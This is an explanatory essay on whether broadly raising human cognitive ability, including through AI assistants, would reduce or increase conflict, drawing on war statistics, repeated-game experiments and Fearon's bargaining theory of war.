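# Does widespread cognitive amplification reduce or increase conflict between people and within politics?

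## What cognitive amplification is and how conflict can be measured

Cognitive amplification is any lasting or on-demand increase in people's ability to reason, learn, plan and solve problems. Schooling, better nutrition in infancy and software that helps people think can all produce it. Philosophers, economists and people who work on AI safety have asked what would happen if nearly everyone had more of it. It could reduce conflict, because people who think further ahead may notice that a lawsuit or a war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. But they may also argue more skilfully for their own side, organise bigger movements and build deadlier weapons.

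### Three routes, and what varies between them

In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) define "cognitive enhancement", a near-synonym of cognitive amplification, broadly as an improvement in the mind's core capacities, whether the change happens inside or outside the head. Their prime example is education, since schools try to improve concentration, memory and critical thinking as well as teach facts. A child who learns to read, for example, can then learn many other things alone.

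Iodised salt is a good example of the biological route. Bostrom and Roache estimate that two billion people have iodine deficiency, and report that deficient populations average 12.5 to 13.5 IQ points below others. (Test-makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.) Adding iodine to salt costs around five US cents per person per year. Drugs looked much less impressive when they wrote, typically improving performance on some laboratory task by 10 to 20%, and nobody knew how far this carried over into ordinary life.

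AI assistance is the newest route to cognitive amplification. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot what a clause in the lease means and what to write back to the landlord. This on-demand gain lasts as long as the tool is available. Bostrom and Roache thought external tools mostly had huge effects on a few tasks, whereas a drug might help a little with everything. General-purpose AI assistants have made that contrast much weaker.

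Amplification can differ in size, in how widely it spreads and in how it affects people's aims. A gain of two IQ points is very different from a gain of forty. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researches human intelligence amplification (HIA), mostly has large gains in mind. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he asks the reader to imagine a gain of 30 or 50 points, enough to turn an average person into a genius.

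The spread of amplification matters because rivals compare themselves with each other. Uneven amplification reaches some people, groups or states earlier or more strongly than others, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Bostrom and Roache observe that if people need an open-minded doctor to prescribe a drug, only those with good connections and good information will get it. Benson-Tilsen assumes open access, partly because restricting access looks unworkable and partly because a restriction would itself cause a lot of conflict.

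More ability need not make anyone's aims kinder. Benson-Tilsen's definition of intelligence includes wisdom, judgement and empathy but not kindness, agreeableness or conscientiousness, and Benson-Tilsen concedes that in practice people will raise whatever they can measure, which mostly means IQ. The essay compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength, which would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control. Schooling usually changes both abilities and aims, because schools teach loyalties and manners along with arithmetic. When a better-schooled population turns out more peaceful, it therefore takes some care to tell which change made it more peaceful.

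### A ladder of conflict

"Conflict" can mean anything from a disagreement about taxes to the Second World War, and something that reduces one kind may well increase another. It therefore helps to separate the kinds and order them by severity.

| Rung | Example | What researchers can count |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Two voters want different tax rates | Distance between survey answers on policy |
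| Dislike | Each distrusts anyone who votes for the other's party | Ratings of the other side |
| Costly dispute | A divorce goes to trial | Lawsuits, strikes, money spent |
| Violence | A crowd burns down a police station | Homicides, riots, attacks |
| War | Two armies fight over a province | Armed conflicts, battle deaths |

Disagreement is often harmless, and a democracy could hardly work without it. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement about policy. The third rung is costly conflict, in which the sides spend or destroy something they could have kept by settling. Riots and wars are also costly conflicts, but they have separate rungs because they kill people.

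The more severe forms of conflict have fairly exact definitions. ACLED, a project that records political violence and protest around the world, defines political violence as the use of force by a group with a political purpose or with distinct political effects, which excludes a bar fight. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) defines an armed conflict as a contest over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force and at least 25 people die in battle within a calendar year. It classifies a conflict as a war if there are at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

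Conflict can skip stages as it escalates, and these can change in different directions. For example, people in a country might argue more but riot less.

### Why fewer wars can mean more deaths

Even on a single rung, conflict can be measured by how often it happens (frequency) or how much damage it does (severity), and the two can move in opposite directions. Deaths from organised violence fell from 310,000 in 2022 to 154,000 in 2023, according to Davies, Engström and colleagues in *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*. Yet the number of conflicts involving a state reached a historic high of 59 in 2023. In 2024 that number rose to 61 while deaths fell slightly further, as Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*.

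In 2025 the count reached 65, the most since the series began in 1946. But Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, puts that year's deaths in these conflicts at about 153,000, fewer than in 2021 or 2022. The count and the death toll can move in opposite directions because a few wars cause most of the deaths. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62% of the year's battle deaths, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* release (2026). Without that war, the count would have been 64, and the death toll would have been less than half as large.

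This lopsidedness is very old. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-twentieth century that deadly quarrels of every size, from homicides to world wars, follow the same statistical patterns. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this claim on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths per war range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>, and Clauset estimates α at 1.53. With that exponent, about three in ten of the wars that exceed any given death toll above that threshold also exceed ten times that toll. An average calculated from such data doesn't stabilize as more wars are added, because a single very large war can change it drastically.

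Wars also seem to start at a steady rate, roughly one every two years, which makes trends hard to prove. Before 1940, a large war (more than 26,625 battle deaths) broke out every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, the average gap was 12.8 years, and many scholars call this period the long peace. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them produced a stretch at least as quiet. The post-war pattern would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from chance. Clauset concludes that the risk may have changed, but not dramatically. Even if cognitive amplification halved the rate of large wars, the effect could therefore go undetected in the record of wars for generations. Dividing deaths by world population doesn't solve this problem, because population has grown so much that the result almost always shows a decline,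 even if wars are as frequent and deadly as ever.

Over a longer period, frequency and severity may have moved in opposite directions. Levy (2014), in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, finds that wars between great powers became rarer over five centuries and more serious in every respect except duration. Amplification could plausibly also make wars rarer but more severe. If it made governments better at both settling disputes and building weapons, and wars became half as common but three times as deadly, total deaths would rise by half, while conflict measured by the number of wars would fall.

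### Where the question came from

The literature on enhancement addressed conflict indirectly. Bostrom and Roache mainly wanted to show that better cognition benefits the public as well as the person who has it. They noted that people with higher measured ability cooperate more in laboratory games and are less likely to become victims of homicide. They used these correlations to argue for public funding and changes to drug regulation, but offered no theory of war or politics.

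In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that a morally corrupt minority could abuse cognitive enhancement. They concluded that improving people's morals is more urgent, according to Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*.

Benson-Tilsen's two essays argue both sides of a different question, whether human intelligence amplification would raise or lower existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, and AGI is AI with human-level ability or better across the board. Both essays assume that AGI would kill everyone unless somebody first works out how to align it with human interests. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) makes the case for amplification. Its most relevant argument is that strong moral majorities usually keep moral deviators in check, and if everyone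 becomes more capable, so does the majority. The essay also suggests that material abundance might explain the improvements of recent centuries, including "less war", though Clauset's result makes the decline in war the least well supported of those improvements.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason Benson-Tilsen could think of why amplification might increase existential risk, including several that the author does not believe. Amplification could set people or countries against one another, for instance over its use, and the conflict could destabilise institutions, making them worse at restraining dangerous AI research. People who missed out might also lose faith that they have any say in the future. A reader who rejects the assumptions about AGI can still take seriously the idea that amplification could cause conflict and destabilise institutions. Benson-Tilsen does not estimate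 how likely any of these possibilities is.

### The reversal test and the adaptation reply

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) give a short argument that, if it succeeds, shows more intelligence would be a good thing. They were responding to critics who feared, among other things, that more intelligent people would be more competitive and better at inventing destructive weapons. They asked whether safely making everyone a little less intelligent would improve matters. Most critics would say no, which commits them to thinking that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, a point from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take a wide range of values has few such points, so it would be quite a coincidence if humanity were at one. If the critics can't explain why it would be, we should suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference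 for an option because it is the existing one.

People do show status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with unreliable but cheaper service. About 60% of each group preferred the service they already had, and fewer than 6% of either group wanted the other group's service.

Benson-Tilsen summarizes the argument in three lines and adds that it is "not actually a proof". Part 2 then gives the reply that laws, regulators and habits of public debate developed around people of roughly present abilities and are partly in equilibrium with them. A fast shift in ability would take society outside the range those arrangements can handle. On this view, the status quo is a local optimum because we built our institutions to fit it, and a sudden drop in ability would be disruptive for the same reason as a sudden rise.

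Bostrom and Ord had anticipated something close to this, which they called transition costs. They answered that society would bear these costs only once, while the benefits would be permanent. In their second thought experiment, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to clear, so everyone will gradually become cleverer than before. Surely we should not add more poison to prevent this, and Bostrom and Ord infer that we should welcome the same enhancement without the poison.

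This works well against worries about school curricula and tax codes, the transition costs they discuss, but less well against worries about war. A one-off harm is easy to accept when it is small, and Clauset's figures give no reason to expect the next war to be small. The people in the story also change mildly and gradually, which is the case the adaptation reply does not challenge. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Forty IQ points in a generation is a very large change. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

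A more basic problem is that Bostrom and Ord use the reversal test to judge whether enhancement would be good overall, not whether it would reduce conflict. A critic could accept that lower intelligence would be worse overall and still argue that a less intelligent species would quite possibly kill fewer people in its wars, because it could not have built nuclear weapons. That critic could also claim that further amplification would make wars even deadlier, and would pass the test without showing status quo bias. The less intelligent species might also start more wars or settle fewer quarrels, but the test doesn't help determine whether it would.

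The adaptation reply also has gaps. It assumes that institutions adjust more slowly than people improve, but the judges, diplomats and voters who run those institutions would be amplified too. Benson-Tilsen may be right to expect institutions to benefit little from this, but the essay gives no evidence for it. The reply is also about the speed of change, while the reversal test is about the level of ability, so both could be correct. A more able world could be more peaceful in the end even if the transition increases conflict. To find out, we have to look at how added ability changes people's choices when their interests clash, starting with the simplest case of two parties who will have to deal with each other again.

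## Whether more able people cooperate more in repeated dealings

Two farmers who share an irrigation channel can each take extra water at the other's expense in any season, but over the years both do better if neither does. Game theorists study such relationships with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game that presents two players with the same choice over many rounds. If amplification helps people look past the immediate gain, it should lead them to cooperate more in this game.

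Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, paid students for each round according to these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 (*R*) | 12 |
| You cheat | 50 (*T*) | 25 (*P*) |

In a single round, a player earns more by cheating whatever the partner does. Cheating earns 50 points instead of 48 if the partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the partner cheats. Two players who both reason this way get 25 points each when they could have had 48, so mutual cheating is a small example of conflict that leaves both sides worse off.

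### When cooperation can last

Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner, and that the partner will cooperate until you cheat and then cheat for as long as the game lasts. If you always cooperate, you can expect *R*/(1 − δ) points in total. If you cheat now, you get *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

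*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the points above, cooperation can be sustained if the chance of meeting again is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, or 8%, because cheating gains 2 points now and loses 23 in every later round.

Meeting this condition makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players can also get stuck cheating in every round, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Whoever cooperates first risks earning 12 points instead of 25, so a sensible player also needs some trust. Suppose you think your partner is equally likely to be a conditional cooperator, who cooperates as long as you do, or someone who always cheats. Against the conditional cooperator, cooperating earns you 2 points less now but 23 more in each later round. Against the cheat, you lose 13 points once, then cheat too.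 The expected gain covers the expected loss only if δ is at least 15/38, or about 0.39, which is nearly five times the theoretical minimum.

By the same calculation, if δ is 0.75, cooperating is worthwhile when you think your partner is at least 16% likely to be a conditional cooperator. If δ is 0.5, that likelihood must be at least 38%.

More ability could therefore increase cooperation by helping people notice the later rounds, judge their partners better or keep to a plan.

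### Comparing universities, then comparing students

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at numerous universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100 points on their school's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. This is suggestive, but Proto and colleagues point out that students at different schools also differed in many other ways. Those at higher-scoring schools may have been richer or more used to trusting one another, and either could explain the pattern.

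The 2019 experiment avoided most of this problem by comparing students at a single university, Warwick. The students first took a Raven test, a common measure of reasoning ability that involves picking the missing piece of a visual pattern. When they returned two days later to play, the researchers put those who had scored above the median in one room and the rest in another. The students weren't told the basis for the split, and hardly anyone guessed it. In the main version, 66 higher scorers and 64 lower scorers played a series of repeated games, with a new random partner from the same room for each game. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another.

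The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but by the end the higher scorers were cooperating in 80 to 90% of rounds and the lower scorers in about 40%. The higher scorers do not seem to have been nicer people, since the two groups gave similar answers in a later questionnaire about whether they cooperated because it felt right.

Proto and colleagues attribute most of the gap to errors in carrying out a strategy. None of the strategies they identified involves cheating just after both sides have cooperated, so they counted such cheating as an error. Psychologists call this goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Errors made up only about 2.5% of choices after mutual cooperation, but lower scorers made more of them and the effects accumulated. If each player slips 5% of the time, one of them will break cooperation in about one round in ten. The partner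 then retaliates, and is likely to be warier with the next person.

To test this explanation, the researchers also had students play a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by abandoning a cooperating partner. Both groups soon began cooperating and continued, so ability made a difference only when players could gain by not cooperating.

Some of these "errors" may have been deliberate, since a player who knowingly grabbed 2 extra points would look the same in the data. A later experiment makes this less likely to be the main explanation. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) used data on 394 students at Purdue University. Before each game, the students chose one of ten complete strategies for a computer to carry out. This prevented slips in carrying out a strategy, and ability did not predict cooperation, although abler students did think a step further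 about what other people would choose. If such slips are the main reason abler people cooperate more, a written agreement or an automatic payment could provide some of the benefit of amplification without making anyone cleverer.

### When the game is likely to end soon

Another 110 Warwick students played for the same points but with only a 50% chance of a further round. Higher and lower scorers now cooperated at similarly low rates, except in one higher-scoring session, where cooperation rose.

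A 50% chance is far above the 8% minimum, but at these odds cooperation still needs about 38% of partners to be conditional cooperators. Proto and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the higher scorers were by the last few games, so cooperating conditionally and always cheating earned almost exactly the same, about 30 points a round. The abler students were therefore missing little by not cooperating more. Among the lower scorers only 23% were conditional cooperators, so cheating earned more. Ability made people respond more accurately to their incentives, and we should expect it to do the same where the incentives favour cheating.

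The researchers also sorted students by personality. More agreeable groups initially cooperated about 10 percentage points more than less agreeable ones, but this advantage faded with experience. More conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious. In this game, kindness had a smaller and shorter-lived effect than ability, which bears on the worry that amplification would make people cleverer without making them kinder. But the game is designed so that far-sighted selfishness and kindness lead to the same choices, which is not true of many other situations.

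### Mixed company

People rarely deal only with others of similar ability. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) therefore compared groups sorted by ability with mixed groups. The study had 214 participants in Heidelberg and used the same points and 75% chance of another round.

In the first 20 games, groups of only lower scorers cooperated about 22 percentage points less than mixed groups and earned 5.6 fewer points per round. Groups of only higher scorers cooperated about 10 percentage points more than mixed groups and earned 2.5 more points per round. Mixing therefore raised the lower scorers' earnings, reduced the higher scorers' earnings by less, and increased total earnings. In the later games, the higher scorers' loss was too small to distinguish from chance, while the lower scorers' gain was as large as before.

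The lower scorers seem to have learned from their partners. They departed from their strategy about 7% of the time in sorted groups and about 4% in mixed groups. The share who seemed to cheat in every round fell from 29% to 13%.

The higher scorers became harsher in mixed groups, where they were less likely to keep cooperating after a partner had cheated them. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players gradually adopt whichever strategy earns the most against the people around them. Slips make cooperation less profitable because each one can set off a round of retaliation, whereas someone who always cheats has no cooperation to lose. Unforgiving strategies therefore spread as slips become more common, and if slips are common enough, only constant cheating survives.

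*Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025) reports a replication of the 2022 study, large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting effects of the original size. It confirms that ability does not predict cooperation in the first round, that more able players are more likely to cooperate conditionally, and that they make fewer errors.

### When people can see the gap

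In all these mixed groups, players did not know how able their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) showed some players their own score on the Raven test and roughly what their partner had scored. The screen displayed a line from 0 to 36, the range of possible scores, with a yellow dot for the player's score and a short green band for the partner's. Other participants played the same game with that part of the screen blank.

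When the scores were visible, players opened with cooperation about 12 percentage points less often. The drop was clearest for the more able member of a pair, and it was larger when the gap between the two was wider. Evidence on whether the less able member also cooperated less is mixed, but they earned about 2.3 points less in opening rounds because of the change, while the more able member neither gained nor lost much. The prisoner's dilemma part of the study had only 100 participants in six sessions, and people in the same session influence each other, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

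Lambrecht and colleagues also tried a game called the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. When the favoured player got 48 points and the other got 25, more able players insisted on the better share more often if the ability scores were visible, and pairs failed to coordinate more often. When the other player's share was only 12, this no longer happened, and the less able players did better with the scores visible. The researchers suggest that the less able players refused to give way because doing so would have left them with so little, and that the more able players expected this.

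### Even and uneven amplification

These results give some reason to expect that amplification would reduce everyday conflict if it reached nearly everyone. Part of the benefit comes from other people's ability. In the 2019 experiment, after equal experience, the best available strategy earned about 42 points a round among higher scorers and 37 among lower scorers, so a player who was no better at the game would still have gained from having more reliable partners.

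Uneven amplification looks less harmful than one might fear if nobody can see who has it. Mixing players of different ability raised total earnings, because the less able gained more than the abler lost. But outside the laboratory, people can usually tell who is amplified from a job title or how someone argues. Lambrecht's results suggest they would then trust each other less.

It is harder to say how amplifying everyone equally would affect this distrust. The abler players may have doubted that their partners could follow the game at all, in which case raising everyone's ability would help by enabling them to follow it. Or they may have reacted to the gap in ability itself, which would remain if everyone gained the same amount. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

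All these games also give both players the same two choices and the same possible payoffs. Outside the games, a more able landlord can set the terms of a lease, and an amplified state may become stronger than its neighbour, which changes what each could win by fighting. The experiments leave out such advantages, so they probably understate the dangers of uneven amplification.

### From the laboratory to society

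Proto and colleagues suggest that early childhood programmes, if they raise intelligence, could also increase cooperation in society, at least where people deal with each other repeatedly. In a blog post, Proto went further and proposed that policies to reduce conflict in poor areas could aim to develop cognitive ability. This is a large extrapolation from games played for small sums of money.

At Warwick, a point was worth 0.4 pence, so a player gained less than a penny extra by cheating a cooperator, a tiny amount compared with the value of continued cooperation. If cheating a cooperator paid 80 points instead of 50, the minimum chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation would rise from 0.08 to 0.58. Greater intelligence does not lower that threshold, and more intelligent people may be quicker to notice the larger payoff from cheating.

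The participants were also mostly university students, and in Heidelberg the higher scorers came close to full cooperation in opening rounds, so they had little room to cooperate more. We can't infer from this how people with IQs 40 points higher still would behave, especially in situations more complicated than choosing between two buttons.

Nobody in these experiments became more able. The experiments compared people who already differed, and those with higher scores may also have had different schooling and habits. The researchers checked for this and found that the high and low groups in the main game were similar in personality and cultural background. That makes the comparison much better than one between universities, but it still doesn't test enhancement. A drug that improved people's memory might not stop them from giving in to temptation, and neither would a chatbot that they consulted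 only after a quarrel had started.

Many dealings happen only once, as when a tourist buys a carpet or two drivers collide, so there is no long-term reason to cooperate. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) shows that, across experiments, people cooperate more often in the first round when later rounds are more likely. Ability may still affect one-off dealings. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos cite a one-off trust game, run by Burks and colleagues in 2009, in which people with higher scores handed over more money at the start. When they moved second, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones, whereas purely selfish players would have returned nothing to either.

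Group size also matters. In *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2018), players in pairs and in a multiplayer game both began by cooperating about 60% of the time. Cooperation became almost universal in the pairs after about 70 rounds, but fell to around 20% in the larger game. The two experiments differed in other ways, so group size may not be the whole reason. But a player in a pair can punish a cheat without hurting anyone else, which is often impossible among the thousands of people who share a fishery or a tax system. Almost all the evidence on how ability affects cooperation comes from pairs.

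Cooperation inside a group can harm people outside it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners cooperate by keeping quiet, and if both do, the police can't convict them of the serious crime. Gangs and cartels face the same problem of trust. Gill and Rosokha cite work by Han and colleagues (2026), who found that petrol station managers with higher cognitive skill charged higher prices. Han and colleagues think that abler managers foresee how rivals will respond to a price cut. This foresight helps stations avoid price wars, but drivers pay more.

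War depends on cooperation. Mathew (2026), in *Cooperation*, lists it alongside food sharing and childcare as an activity in which people make sacrifices to benefit others. Soldiers who are loyal to each other make an army more effective, and allies who keep their promises can fight for longer. Amplification could therefore reduce quarrels within two countries while making a war between them more destructive. Whether they go to war depends on whether their governments can find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

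## Whether better-informed opponents settle instead of fighting

If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree to that outcome in a treaty and save the lives and money. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why they so often fail to do so. The answer matters for amplification because some of the reasons have nothing to do with poor reasoning.

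Suppose two people have to divide $100. If they can't agree, each pays $20 to fight, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning a prize worth 1, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the losses each side would suffer from fighting, whoever wins, as a share of the prize. A will accept anything above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will give up anything below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The settlements in between, which both sides prefer to fighting, make up the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever fighting would cause any loss.

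This assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's survival, and that the two sides can divide the prize. Fearon argues that even when the prize itself can't be split, like the Spanish throne in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, governments can almost always add money or other issues to a deal. The United States, for example, bought both Louisiana and Alaska. He adds that even Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When governments can't compromise, the cause is usually domestic politics or one of the problems below.

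Fearon sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the losses. That leaves two main explanations for war. One side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it, or the two sides may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. The states in Fearon's models already reason perfectly and still fight some wars, so extra reasoning ability alone would not prevent those wars.

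### When both sides expect to do well

Real governments do not reason perfectly, so amplification could help somewhat. Suppose A and B disagree about who would win, and amplification changes their situation in two steps.

| | A's chance, according to A | A's chance, according to B | Cost of fighting, each | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before amplification | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | War |
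| Better estimates | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Deal |
| Better estimates and cheaper fighting | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | War |

At first A wants a share of at least 0.70 and B offers at most 0.60, so they fight. Better reasoning then brings their estimates of how a fight would end closer together, and any split that gives A between 0.60 and 0.65 suits both. But if amplification also halves the losses each side expects from fighting, say because drones replace soldiers, A's minimum rises above the most B will offer, and no split suits both.

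In general, a deal exists only if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the two costs combined. Amplification therefore prevents this kind of war if it reduces disagreement by more than it reduces the cost of fighting. It could also raise that cost. If new weapons doubled each side's cost to 0.20, A and B could settle even with their original estimates, but any war that still happened would be much worse.

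The economist John Harsanyi argued that two perfectly rational people with the same information should reach the same conclusion. They should also treat each other's confidence as evidence, which A and B in the table fail to do. On this view, a lasting gap between their estimates must come from wishful thinking, the difficulty of forecasting a war, or secrets. Amplification could plausibly help with forecasting, and perhaps with wishful thinking, but it doesn't remove secrets.

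Fearon gives some reason to think that secrets are not the main source of disagreements about strength. If they were, a government that met unexpected stubbornness should conclude that its opponent was stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of a government reasoning this way in a crisis, though governments often change their minds about how willing an opponent is to fight. This suggests that many disagreements about strength are mistakes that better analysis could correct, which is encouraging for amplification. But the evidence is weak, because it is one scholar's impression of the diplomatic record.

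The same arithmetic applies to lawsuits. Suppose a builder sues a customer for $100,000, and each will spend $10,000 on a trial whatever the result. If the builder expects to win with probability 0.8 and the customer puts the builder's chance at 0.5, the builder wants at least $70,000 and the customer will pay at most $60,000, so they go to court. Fearon notes that legal scholars first explained trials by such differences in expectations, and later traced the differences to what each side privately knew about its case. Unlike diplomats, courts can order the parties to hand over documents and can enforce a settlement. But the last row of the table applies to lawsuits too. An AI assistant makes a settlement more likely if it gives both sides a realistic forecast, but it makes a trial cheaper if it drafts their court papers for free. Counts of AI-assisted lawsuits can help show which effect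 is larger.

### Secrets and bluffs

Japan and Russia went to war in 1904 after failing to agree on Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and few foreigners knew how much the Japanese army had improved. Russia might have made a better offer if Japan could have shared what it knew. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing its war plans would have hurt Japan's chances of winning.

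Amplification might not have helped, because it might have made the Japanese staff better at hiding information as well as making the Russian staff better at finding it.

Talking doesn't solve the problem either. If a fierce threat from B would make A demand less, B does best to make the threat whether or not it means to fight, so A learns nothing from it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Governments can make threats more believable by mobilising troops or staking their reputations. These steps are informative because they create a real risk of war, which would deter a government that was bluffing.

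Two sides can fight even when they agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose A has an even chance of victory and would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, and knows only that B's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.3. A could guarantee peace by demanding half the prize, but in Fearon's model A does best by demanding 0.6. B accepts that demand two times in three and fights otherwise, which gives A about 0.53 on average. A more intelligent A would still make this demand, while a less intelligent one might be too cautious to.

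### When learning one's own strength gets cheaper

Governments gather private information, for example through secret exercises and weapons tests. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, model the decision to gather it. One state (the receiver) is unsure how well it would do in a war and can pay to find out. The other (the proposer) can't see whether the receiver has done so. The proposer then makes a single offer, which the receiver either accepts or rejects by going to war.

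To see how this works, suppose that each side has an even chance of winning and expects to lose 0.2 by fighting. War is then worth 0.3 to the receiver on average, but its true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. (Assume that half of this uncertainty is about who would win and half is about the receiver's costs.) The model's formulas then give three results:

- If learning costs more than 0.05, the receiver stays ignorant. The proposer offers exactly 0.3, the receiver accepts, and there is no war.
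- If learning costs slightly less than 0.05, the receiver learns about two thirds of the time. Half of those times, it finds that it would do better by fighting. The risk of war jumps from zero to one in three.
- If learning costs almost nothing, the receiver always learns. The proposer expects this and raises its offer to about 0.43, which is enough to satisfy most receivers. The risk falls to one in six.

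The jump happens at 0.05 because that is what information is worth to an ignorant receiver who is offered 0.3. This offer leaves the receiver undecided about whether to fight, which is when information is most useful. The receiver has an even chance of learning that war is worth more than the offer, by 0.1 on average, so the expected gain from learning is 0.05. A proposer who offers an ignorant opponent the least it will accept therefore gives it the most reason to find out its own strength.

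When uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, war is also most likely at moderate learning costs, but for a different reason. The proposer sometimes makes a low offer meant for a receiver that knows its own strength, and a receiver that has learned nothing rejects it. Learning can then prevent a war, because a receiver that discovers it is weak will accept the low offer.

AI that can analyse a country's own exercises and supply lines should make this kind of learning easier. If learning is now so hard that no state attempts it, making it easier will raise the risk of war before lowering it, and the risk won't return to zero. If learning is already fairly easy, making it easier should reduce the risk. Gibilisco and colleagues don't estimate which case describes real states. In their model, only one side can learn, and it can't reveal what it finds, although they suggest that a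 state might sometimes gain from publicising that it had run an exercise while keeping the results secret.

Knowledge that both sides share should have a different effect. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev (2025) on the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. Uncertainty about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict at first, but conflict declined once rulers had learned from battles what cannons could do. Amplification may therefore be safer when it improves analysis of facts that everyone can see than when it helps each government study its own secrets.

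### A side that is about to fall behind

Uneven amplification could cause a war even if neither side had secrets. Suppose the prize now yields 1 every year forever, and both sides value a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year, so owning the whole prize permanently is worth 10. B has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but A is about to amplify its scientists and officers, which will cut B's chance to 30% from next year. Fighting a war reduces B's payoff by 1.

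If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, a war next year will be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so A will then be able to avoid a fight by offering B just 2. Even if A gives B the entire prize this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so B attacks.

Both would be better off with a permanent split. If B received 0.55 every year, the deal would be worth 5.5 to B and 4.5 to A, while A can expect less than 4 from a war today. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep giving B so much, and B knows this.

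Clearing up misunderstandings would not help, because neither side misunderstands the other. Fearon stresses that B may fight even if it doesn't expect A to attack later or think A is especially greedy. B fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger. If B is also amplified a little, the only effect may be that it notices its coming decline sooner.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, and German leaders in 1914 did fear Russia's growing strength. Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war, since the German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear probably made them more willing to risk war.

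The speed of the change matters a great deal. In Fearon's model, B attacks if

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the value of next year relative to this year (0.9 in the example). If A's chance rises from 40% to 45%, A can still buy peace by giving up nearly all of this year's prize. If it rises to 46% in a single year, A can't. Yet A could climb all the way to 70% in peace if it gained five points a year, because it could compensate B at each step.

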